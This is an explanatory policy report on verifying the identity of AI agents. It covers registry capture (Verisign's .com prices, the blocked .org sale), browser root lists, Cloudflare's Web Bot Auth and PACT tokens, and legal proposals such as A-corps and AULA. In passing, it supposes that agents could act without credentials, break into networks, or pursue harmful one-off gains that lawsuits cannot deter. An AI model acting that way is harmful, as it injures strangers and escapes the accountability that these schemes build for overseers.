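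Capture means that a party controls a scheme and uses it for its own gain, at the expense of the people the scheme should serve. Suppose most hotels refused any agent that didn't appear in one particular registry. The registry's owner could exploit this in several ways:

- It could raise its fees, because an operator that left would lose access to the hotels.
- It could set rules that shut out rivals, such as a minimum volume of traffic that only large operators reach.
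- It could favour its own agents, for example by approving them faster. This is called self-preference.
- It could use the list for a purpose nobody built it for. A list meant to stop fraud could also keep out agents that compare prices.

Having this power isn't the same as abusing it. Some gatekeepers have used their position mainly to make others behave better.

### Why it is hard to leave

The network effect that helps a scheme spread also makes it hard for users to leave. In the earlier example based on Ozment and Schechter's model, each user pays 1 and gets a benefit of 3 when everyone has adopted. Suppose a rival offers an equally good scheme for free, but only 5% of users have moved to it. They get a benefit of 0.67, while those who stayed get 2.95. The owner of the first scheme can therefore raise its price from 1 to almost 2.3 before anyone else gains by switching. All users would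 be better off if they moved to the free scheme together, but anyone who moved early would lose.

The trap is much weaker if users can belong to both schemes. If the hotel's software accepts credentials from either, an operator can choose the cheaper one without losing access to the hotel.

An operator that leaves can also lose its history. Web Bot Auth identifies an agent by its address, so an operator that swapped its .com name for a cheaper one would start again with no reputation. It would also have to keep paying for the old name, since the next owner could publish a new key there and sign requests as the same agent.

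### The price of a .com name

Verisign runs .com under two contracts. Its contract with ICANN makes it the only operator, and its contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, limits the wholesale price that registrars pay. In 2018, NTIA agreed to repeal the existing price controls and let Verisign seek increases of up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year term (NTIA, 2018).

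The prices below come from Domain Name Wire and from a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jerrold Nadler sent to the government (Office of Senator Warren, 2024).

| Date | Wholesale price per year |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $7.85 |
| 2022 | $8.97 |
| September 2023 | $9.59 |
| September 2024 | $10.26 |
| November 2026 | $10.97 |
| End of the current contract, if Verisign takes every increase | $13.42 |

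The latest .com price increase costs owners only 71 cents a year per name, so no single owner has much reason to fight it. Across some 159 million names, it adds up to about $113 million a year.

Some of the price increase since 2018 offsets inflation, so Verisign's margin is better evidence of its power than the increase is. In the first quarter of 2026, Verisign had costs of $135 million and managed 176.1 million .com and .net names, so its costs were about $3 per name per year (Verisign, 2026). The Dutch registry charges about half as much as Verisign for a .nl name, even though it spreads its costs over far fewer names.

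Verisign's defenders can point to its reliability. The company says its service for finding .com and .net addresses has been available without interruption for more than 28 years. Verisign also processed 11.5 million new .com and .net registrations in that quarter. Those buyers could have picked another ending, so lock-in can't explain all of the demand.

Murphy (2026) reports in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* that Verisign's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, complains that registrars may resell names at any price while his company's price is capped. But registrars have to compete for customers, whereas Verisign has no competitor in running .com.

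The government had given up much of its leverage. NTIA's *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024) says that a lower .com price would be in the public interest, but that the agency couldn't change the contract unless Verisign agreed. Months of talks failed, and the contract renewed automatically. NTIA kept it because prices could have risen further without it. The American Economic Liberties Project's *A Call for .Com-petition* argues instead that ending the agreement would have forced Verisign and ICANN to renegotiate their own contract.

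Warren and Nadler accuse Verisign of having "captured" ICANN. In 2020 ICANN agreed to let Verisign raise its prices by the maximum the government allowed, and Verisign agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years. ICANN also collects a fee on each .com registration. These payments create a clear conflict of interest, though they don't prove that ICANN would have refused the price increase without them.

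### The attempted sale of .org

The Internet Society nearly sold the registry for .org, a domain many charities use, to a private equity firm. In November 2019 it announced the sale of Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. The registry held 10.5 million names, so Ethos was offering about $108 for each. The Internet Society would have gained a large endowment, but owners of .org names would have depended on a company that needed to earn back the purchase price.

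ICANN could stop the sale because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN asked the registry for more information three times, and the registry offered public-interest commitments. iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital* reports that California's attorney general pressed ICANN to refuse.

ICANN rejected the $1.13 billion buyout of .org on 30 April 2020. According to Digital Trends, it objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that was "bound to serve the interests of its corporate stakeholders" and had no meaningful plan to protect .org's users. *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (Murphy, 2020) reports that Ethos, the prospective buyer, said the refusal set a dangerous precedent. The Internet Society complained that ICANN had acted as a regulator, which it was never meant to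 be.

That complaint has some merit, because ICANN's criteria weren't obvious in advance. Namecheap, a registrar, had formally alleged that ICANN failed to disclose them. ICANN's *Consideration of BAMC's Recommendation on Reconsideration Request 20-1* (2020) shows that the board took up Namecheap's request on 20 May, almost three weeks after deciding on the sale.

The refusal kept .org with a non-profit, but it depended on the judgement of an organisation that agreed to higher .com prices the same year.

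### The power of the root lists

Browser makers have power over certificate authorities, even without a contract, because a certificate is worthless to a website if browsers reject it. They have used this power to stop accepting certificates from authorities that handled keys carelessly, and to make the rest record their certificates in public logs. Both measures protected users, and customers of a rejected authority could buy a certificate from another one.

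The same power lets a few browser makers overrule everyone else. In 2019 certificate authorities voted down a Google proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and the other main browsers followed, so the limit took effect despite the vote. The change was defensible because shorter lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key.

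Google also issues certificates itself, so it helps decide which of its competitors stay in business. It has given specific, public reasons for removing certificate authorities, which makes favouritism easier to spot. Browser makers have less to gain from capture than Verisign does, because they don't sell places on their lists and a user who distrusts a browser can install another in minutes.

### Web Environment Integrity

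In 2023 Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website, such as a hotel's, request an attestation of a visitor's browser, operating system and device. The attestation would have relied on parts of the device that its owner can't alter, so a bot couldn't pass as an ordinary phone just by claiming to be one.

Mozilla (2026), which makes Firefox, explains that Google's proposal would have taken control from users in two ways. An attester would have decided which devices and operating systems to approve, and each website would then have decided which software to admit. If many websites had accepted only a few approved browsers, hardly anyone could have launched a new one. Developers posted many objections on the proposal's public discussion pages, and Google abandoned it the same year it was proposed.

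It addressed a real problem. Bots post spam, try out stolen passwords and overwhelm websites with traffic, and Mozilla says they now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop them, faster and more reliably than people do. Apple has used a less intrusive form of attestation since 2022. Its Private Access Tokens are single-use, and websites can't use them to link a person's visits. But users can get them only on devices whose manufacturers keep overall control. Mozilla warns that if such tokens spread, access to the web could depend on owning expensive hardware from a few companies.

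### Cloudflare's many roles

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, tests signatures on its own network, decides which operators that network recognises, and sells websites tools to admit, block or charge them. In August 2026 it also announced wallets that would give agents a verifiable identity and a way to pay (Cloudflare, 2026). Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* promotes further services that let agents search a website and measure how visible a business is to them.

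These roles give Cloudflare an opportunity for every form of capture, though none of its critics shows that it has favoured its own agents or raised prices for identified agents. Agent Community calls Cloudflare's list of trusted agents "centralized and curated" and says the rules are both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

A critical post on rud.is (2026) argues that when Cloudflare decides who counts as a real visitor, it is partly deciding about its own products, because it handles encryption for a large share of websites and now also hosts AI agents. The post also repeats an objection to Cloudflare's claim that about 58% of web requests were automated. That figure covered only requests for web pages, and Cloudflare's dashboard showed that people still made about two-thirds of all requests. Both figures could be correct, but a company that sells protection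 from bots benefits from the higher figure for automated traffic.

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a registry format that lets others keep lists of agents too. Each list is a text file of web addresses where agents' keys can be found. A university could publish a list of research agents, for example, and a hotel's website could load it alongside Cloudflare's. Each agent can also publish a card with its operator's name, a contact address, its purpose and how many requests to expect. Cloudflare says it wants to avoid locking in customers or small websites. It publishes its own trusted list in this format, so websites that don't use Cloudflare can import it.

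The format makes it possible to leave, but leaving may not be common. Few hotel owners will compare lists of keys, and most will probably keep their security provider's default, as most domain owners did with DNSSEC. When Cloudflare published the proposal, it was still working on adding these lists to the tools its customers use.

In response, Cloudflare also points to the IETF, whose working group now controls the Web Bot Auth specification. Any engineer can take part in the group, and Cloudflare can't change the text alone. But the IETF has no control over which agents Cloudflare recognises.

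The coalition that Cloudflare announced in November 2026, Trusted Agent Delegation, is harder to judge because the other members are unnamed. It starts from what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle. According to Rijo, this holds that the relationship between users and websites, and each party's security responsibilities, should stay the same when an agent comes between them. The principle protects websites, which are Cloudflare's customers, from changes that agents might bring, even though it sounds neutral. Some users would welcome some of those changes, such as agents that skip advertisements. Outsiders can't tell whether any member of the coalition speaks for those users or for small agent makers.

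### How PACT would work

Cloudflare announced PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens, in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's description starts from the idea that the hotel doesn't need to know who a visitor is, as long as no visitor can make thousands of requests. In the hotel example, it would take three steps:

1. A company that already knows the traveller, such as a VPN provider they pay, gives their browser a few tokens. Mozilla calls this company an Anchor. A paid subscription works because a fraudster can't cheaply obtain thousands of them.
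2. The browser exchanges a token for a credential with a hidden balance. The hotel's own server can handle the exchange, or the hotel can appoint another company. Whoever does so is the Moderator, and it learns only that the token came from one of the Anchors it trusts.
3. The browser presents the credential on each visit. The hotel learns whether the balance is high enough, but not the amount or the traveller's identity. The Moderator can raise the balance after normal visits and lower it after abuse.

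An AI agent could carry its user's credentials, so the user would answer for what the agent did. Alternatively, the agent's operator could become an Anchor and vouch for its own agents.

The privacy protection makes it harder to keep the system open. Because the Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, it has trouble noticing when an Anchor is careless. It also has to give every newcomer the same starting balance, in practice the one its weakest Anchor deserves. Both problems give the Moderator a reason to accept only a few well-known Anchors, and Mozilla acknowledges that this could create a new kind of gatekeeper. Mozilla proposes a calculation on encrypted data that would show how much abuse came through each Anchor without revealing anything about individual visitors.

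Moderators could become powerful too. One company could serve as Moderator for many websites, and abuse on one would then reduce a visitor's access to all the others. Mozilla's safeguard is to let each website choose and change its Moderator, but Mozilla admits that this won't reverse the existing concentration among companies that fight bots.

### From optional to required

The critic at rud.is accepts most of PACT's cryptography but expects the tokens to become compulsory without anyone deciding that they should. At first, a token only lets a visitor skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors have tokens, website operators grow more suspicious of those who don't, and each operator can tighten its rules a little for sensible reasons.

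Ozment and Schechter's model supports this prediction. In the earlier example, a website that turned away visitors without credentials lost contact worth 4(1 − x), where x is the share of visitors with credentials. That loss is 3.6 when 10% of visitors have credentials and 0.4 when 90% do. With HTTPS, too, Chrome's permission prompt became tolerable only after most pages were encrypted. An identity scheme that succeeds will therefore tend to become harder to refuse, even if its designers wanted it to stay voluntary.

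The post also predicts that people will sell tokens, and that the obvious defence will be to tie tokens to approved hardware, which would bring back much of Web Environment Integrity. Mozilla's adjustable balances would limit the damage, because a credential that someone buys and abuses soon loses its value, but people could still sell fresh ones.

In June, PACT was still an outline. Mozilla's version allows many kinds of Anchor and falls back on CAPTCHAs or logins for people without tokens, which addresses part of the criticism. It doesn't specify who could challenge a refusal, or guarantee that websites will never penalise visitors without tokens.

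### Small agent makers and open software

A person who runs an open-source agent at home might do better under PACT than under Cloudflare's list of recognised agents, because the agent could use its owner's credentials and wouldn't need a minimum amount of traffic. A small company that runs agents for customers would have a harder time. It could become an Anchor, but it would have to persuade Moderators to accept it before it had a track record.

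Some software has no individual user to vouch for it. The rud.is post mentions the Internet Archive's crawlers and the scanners researchers use to look for security flaws across the internet. People on old hardware or unusual browsers that can't take part in issuing tokens could also be affected. According to the post, the announcement conceded that independent developers and users of less common browsers "might find it harder".

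Large agent operators are better protected from being blocked than small ones, because websites need their users. A hotel may lose many bookings if it blocks Muse, but almost none if it blocks a hobbyist's agent. In *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, Sine (2026) warns that a handful of AI platforms could use this power to become toll booths between businesses and customers. Sine is chief strategy and legal officer at GoDaddy, which sells the domain names that would give businesses a place of their own online. His company's commercial interest doesn't rule out the risk he describes.

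### Which safeguards have worked?

Having several issuers worked well for website certificates. Let's Encrypt could offer certificates for free, and browsers could remove bad authorities without cutting websites off, but security depends on the weakest issuer. Only one company runs the .com registry, and the price of a .com domain keeps rising.

Portable identifiers reduce dependence on some providers but not others. A hotel can move its .com name between registrars, which forces them to compete, but it can't move the name to another registry. Agent operators that sign with their own domain can likewise change hosting companies and keep their reputation. Customers of Amazon's agent service can't do this while they all share one key.

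Public logs have exposed mistakes by certificate authorities. They would be less useful for exposing a biased registry, because a list of approved agents omits rejected applicants. The registry would also have to publish its refusals and the reasons for them.

Appeals have a weaker record. Namecheap's request didn't reach ICANN's board until after the .org decision. If a dominant registry wrongly removed an operator, the operator could lose most of its customers while it waited for an appeal. Appeals would need short deadlines, or the registry would have to keep operators listed during appeals unless their agents were causing harm.

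Separating list-keeping from selling has worked for the limited purpose of preventing favouritism. NTIA's agreement bars Verisign from acting as a registrar for .com, so it can't favour its own registrar over competitors, though it can still overcharge all registrars. Most registries don't face this restriction. Neither Google's root list nor Cloudflare's list of agents has a comparable separation. The Agent Name Service plans to limit any one company's committee seats, but that wouldn't by itself stop a member from selling registrations.

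Competition law has done little to limit Verisign's power over .com so far. A group that included website owners sued Verisign in 2005, and the case settled in 2011. The Justice Department warned in 2008 that Verisign had "significant market power", yet Warren and Nadler were still asking the department to act in 2024. NTIA's agreement expressly gives Verisign no immunity from competition law, so a future case remains possible. A small agent maker shut out of a dominant registry probably couldn't survive six years of litigation, so it would need protection in the registry's rules from the start.

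## What do governments now require or propose for AI agents?

A law could protect small agent makers by creating a registry with fair rules for admission and appeals. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a registry, and neither requires an agent to prove its operator's identity to a website. Their laws mostly aim to stop machines from passing as people. Academics and lawyers have proposed compulsory registries that would go much further than these laws.

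### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If a travel agency's AI agent phones a hotel, the receptionist should learn that the caller is a machine, but there may be nobody to inform if the agent fills in the hotel's booking form instead. Even on the phone, the AI agent doesn't have to name its operator or the traveller.

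The AI Act also provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers enter their own details and a description of the product. An ordinary booking agent isn't on the Act's high-risk list, and the database entries contain no key that a hotel could use to check a visiting agent. The EU's digital identity wallets offer stronger proof, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that the EU designed them for citizens.

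Some American states also require disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks. These laws mainly protect people from bots used by companies or campaigns, so they do little to help a hotel, for example, identify a customer's bot.

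Otsuka and colleagues compared the rules in five jurisdictions in April 2026. The measures they found in Asia also do not require agents to identify their operators to websites.

| Country | Measure | Status in April 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Marking content that AI generated |
| China | Rules on virtual humans | Draft | Includes a ban on bypassing authentication |
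| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | Guidance | How organisations should govern their agents |
| Singapore | Addendum on securing agentic AI | Guidance | Includes false identities and authentication |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Law with no binding obligations | Encouraging innovation |

An agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still break China's labelling rules. Otsuka and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction had settled who is liable for what an autonomous agent does.

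### NIST's voluntary programme

As of April, the United States had no federal law on AI identity. Much of the federal work takes place at NIST, which is developing guidance. In a February concept paper, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task, how to revoke an agent's keys, and how to use records to prove that a person had authorised an action. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide, but the project was still in planning in November.

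On 17 February NIST also launched a broader programme, described in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the planned output as "voluntary guidelines".

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that people were sharing their own passwords with agents. A company can avoid this internally by using existing protocols to give each agent a separate identity, but a website has much less control over a customer's agent. FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would link agents to their users. NIST concludes that the secure option also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords. Let's Encrypt succeeded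 with small websites for much the same reason.

NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October, and NIST plans more publications and an online resource hub. None of this requires hotels to check agents or operators to identify them.

Governments can still turn voluntary standards into requirements for their own agencies, as the United States did with DMARC. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign counterparts recommend treating every agent as a distinct identity, according to Enterprise Security Tech. But PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the intelligence community's chief information officer, said the government had no unified identity system for agents. His office planned to begin testing tools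 in the autumn.

### Identifying cloud customers

Governments could also identify the people who rent the computers that agents run on. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rested mainly on an order from Trump's first term, so the revocation didn't remove their legal basis.

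Such checks would help investigators more than they would help the hotel, because police could ask the cloud company who had rented a server, but the hotel wouldn't see the customer's name. The proposal also left out American customers and agents that people run at home. If one customer ran agents for thousands of others, the cloud company would know only that customer's identity.

### A company run by AI agents

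*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that agents act through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold money, make contracts and be sued in its own name. If its agents damaged a hotel's business, the hotel could sue the A-corp without first working out which model or sub-agent was at fault.

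A booking would involve four steps:

1. A person forms an A-corp and discloses that they own it. A later change of owner takes effect only when it appears in the public record.
2. The registry publishes the A-corp's public keys, and the owner gives the private key to a managing AI agent.
3. The manager gives a booking agent limited authority, for example to spend up to €300 before Friday. The registry can record those limits.
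4. The hotel's software checks the agent's signature and limits against the registry. A €900 booking would fail.

Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to demand registration voluntarily, but not enough of them. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, for example, never had a chance to check its credentials. Dishonest agents can lie, a customer and a business may both prefer anonymity, and some parties would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents to register and businesses to check that they have. Penalties could include shutting unregistered agents out of the financial system and making businesses share liability if they fail to check.

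The proposal is also meant to influence how the agents behave. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its managing agent would therefore have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste the money or get the A-corp sued. A-corps that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that respond to the threat of a lawsuit.

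This requires agents to have goals stable enough for a future loss to affect their behavior. A lawsuit also can't deter an agent that expects to gain more from one harmful act than its A-corp owns. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic one-off harms are an important objection.

The owner's liability would normally be limited to what they had invested. If an A-corp had €100 and caused €5,000 of damage, the hotel might recover only €100. Courts can sometimes make owners pay more, and the hotel could refuse to deal with poorly funded A-corps. Arbel and colleagues see limited liability as a reason to register even before other operators do. But an operator can already get limited liability by forming an ordinary company, so the extra benefit may be small.

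An A-corp's key would also be easier to check than its owner. Arbel and colleagues suggest that existing state company registries could run the system. But Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners, and in the experiments with invented customers, American company-formation firms were especially lax about identity documents. An A-corp registry would need much stricter checks, or a fraudster could name someone else as the owner.

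The proposal's privacy protection is unclear too. Arbel and colleagues compare the system to a card payment, in which the shop sees a valid card but the bank keeps the customer's identity private unless the law requires disclosure. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and record changes publicly. If the hotel can look up the owner, a traveller with their own A-corp has little privacy.

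### Registering the AI system itself

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register AI systems as legal objects linked to identified people or companies. Unlike an A-corp, a registered system would not need to become a company.

Each system would have a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can apply. The software would check the agent's actions as they happened against the document's terms and the laws then in force. Revoking the agent's authority would serve as a legal kill switch.

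Blycha and colleagues want to solve a problem with current protocols, which can establish that an agent had technical permission without establishing who is legally responsible or whether that person had authority to grant that permission. For example, suppose an employee who has no right to spend company money tells an agent to book 50 hotel rooms. The agent's access token may work, but the company may never have validly authorised the purchase.

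Software can easily enforce a €300 limit. Deciding whether a cancellation fee is unfair would be much harder for it, since courts may disagree. Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, analysis of possible attacks, and testing among the work still to do.

| | A-corp | AULA |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | A company run by AI agents, and its human owners | An AI system, linked to an identified person or company |
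| What the check covers | The agent's signature and the limits of its authority | Whether the agent's legal document and current law allow the action |
| What happens to unregistered agents | They could lose access to the financial system, and businesses that fail to check them could share liability | Organisations should refuse to admit them |

Blycha and colleagues would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Arbel and colleagues also describe a milder version limited to high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

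### Copies, home computers and foreign operators

An A-corp could handle copies well as long as they used its credentials. If its manager created 17 sub-agents, each could have its own spending limit, and the A-corp would be liable for all of them. AULA's definition of an agent also includes copies, agents created by other agents, and groups that act together.

In Arbel and colleagues' design, if a copy of an agent acts without a credential, the law would treat the A-corp as having done nothing. A mandate could make it illegal to run such an agent, but the victim would still have to find out where it came from. A car has a visible number plate even when its driver breaks the law, but an agent that breaks into a computer network has no visible equivalent. This weakens the case for the registry, because agents that never show a credential may harm the strangers whom the mandate should protect.

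Agents on home computers would be hard to include. Arbel and colleagues recognise that users can remove the safeguards from open models, so developers can't ensure that every copy identifies itself. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally. A hobbyist might also have to form and maintain an A-corp to let an agent book a room.

The obvious way for the owner to avoid all this is to give the agent a password and let it pose as a person, because Arbel and colleagues promise no new identity checks for people acting for themselves. If hotels were liable for missing an unregistered agent, they might protect themselves by demanding identification from everyone, including the human customers who were promised no new checks.

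An A-corp registered in Delaware might deal with businesses in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day, so Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries recognise one another's registries, subject to minimum standards. A careless country could then register fraudsters who did business everywhere else, much as shell companies do now. Without mutual recognition, though, an honest traveller's agent might need to register in every country it dealt with.

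### Starting with payments

A narrower mandate could cover only payments made by agents. Regulators would supervise far fewer companies than if every website had to check agents, and payment companies already verify many of their customers. Like the EU's "no LEI, no trade" rule, a law could require an agent to have a registered operator before it makes payments above a certain amount.

The payment company would still have to know that an agent was paying, but when an agent types its user's card number into a form, the payment can look like any other. To discourage customers from handing over their ordinary card details, the law could give them better refund rights when they pay through a registered agent. The hotel might also accept such payments more readily if they carried less risk of a dispute.

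The rule would not cover agents that never make payments, but if it failed, it would do less damage than a failed registry that every website depended on.

### Making identity worth having

Courts can already hold companies responsible for some of what their AI systems do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer didn't need an agent registry to identify the company, because the chatbot was on the airline's website. Identification matters more when the victim can't tell who runs the agent.

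Liability alone can give operators a reason to hide. As an invented example, suppose one booking in 100 causes a €1,000 loss to someone else, such as the owner of a stolen card. An operator whom victims can always find would expect to pay €10 per booking. If victims can find only one in five anonymous operators, staying anonymous cuts the expected cost to €2. That €8 saving would discourage operators from registering.

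The law could change this by making a business pay for the losses when it accepts an unidentified agent whose operator nobody can find. The business would then have a reason to refuse unidentified agents or charge them at least €8 more. American card networks did something similar in October 2015, when they shifted the cost of some counterfeit-card fraud to whichever party hadn't adopted chip technology. A rule like this works best when identification is already cheap and available. Otherwise, businesses would mostly turn away honest customers.

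Insurance could spread the cost of rare accidents, but insurers would need to know whom they were covering and what the agent could do. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, under which an operator pays even if it wasn't careless, could discourage the use of agents if operators have no practical way to manage the risk.

The EU is extending product liability to software without creating an agent registry. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Courts will be able to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. But the directive mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a traveller whose agent booked the wrong hotel.

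### Waiting for better standards

Governments have a good case for delaying a general mandate. Otsuka and colleagues consider technology for authenticating running software ready for use, but they found no standard that covers delegation from start to finish. If a law required today's credentials, they might identify the first agent in a chain but lose the record of the authority it passed to the next, much as phone calls lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment.

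Delay can also make later regulation harder. People are already getting used to giving agents their passwords, and companies are building services around that habit. Lawmakers who act later would have to persuade or force them to change. Meanwhile, large companies could set private rules that suit them, which lawmakers might find hard to undo.

Governments could act sooner by requiring a result without choosing a protocol. For example, they could require operators to keep records showing who authorised an agent and what it did. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry groups support records that let organisations reconstruct a failed transaction and assign responsibility. Such a rule would let operators adopt better technology, but it would be harder to enforce than the American order on federal email, because an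 inspector would have to ask each operator for its private logs.
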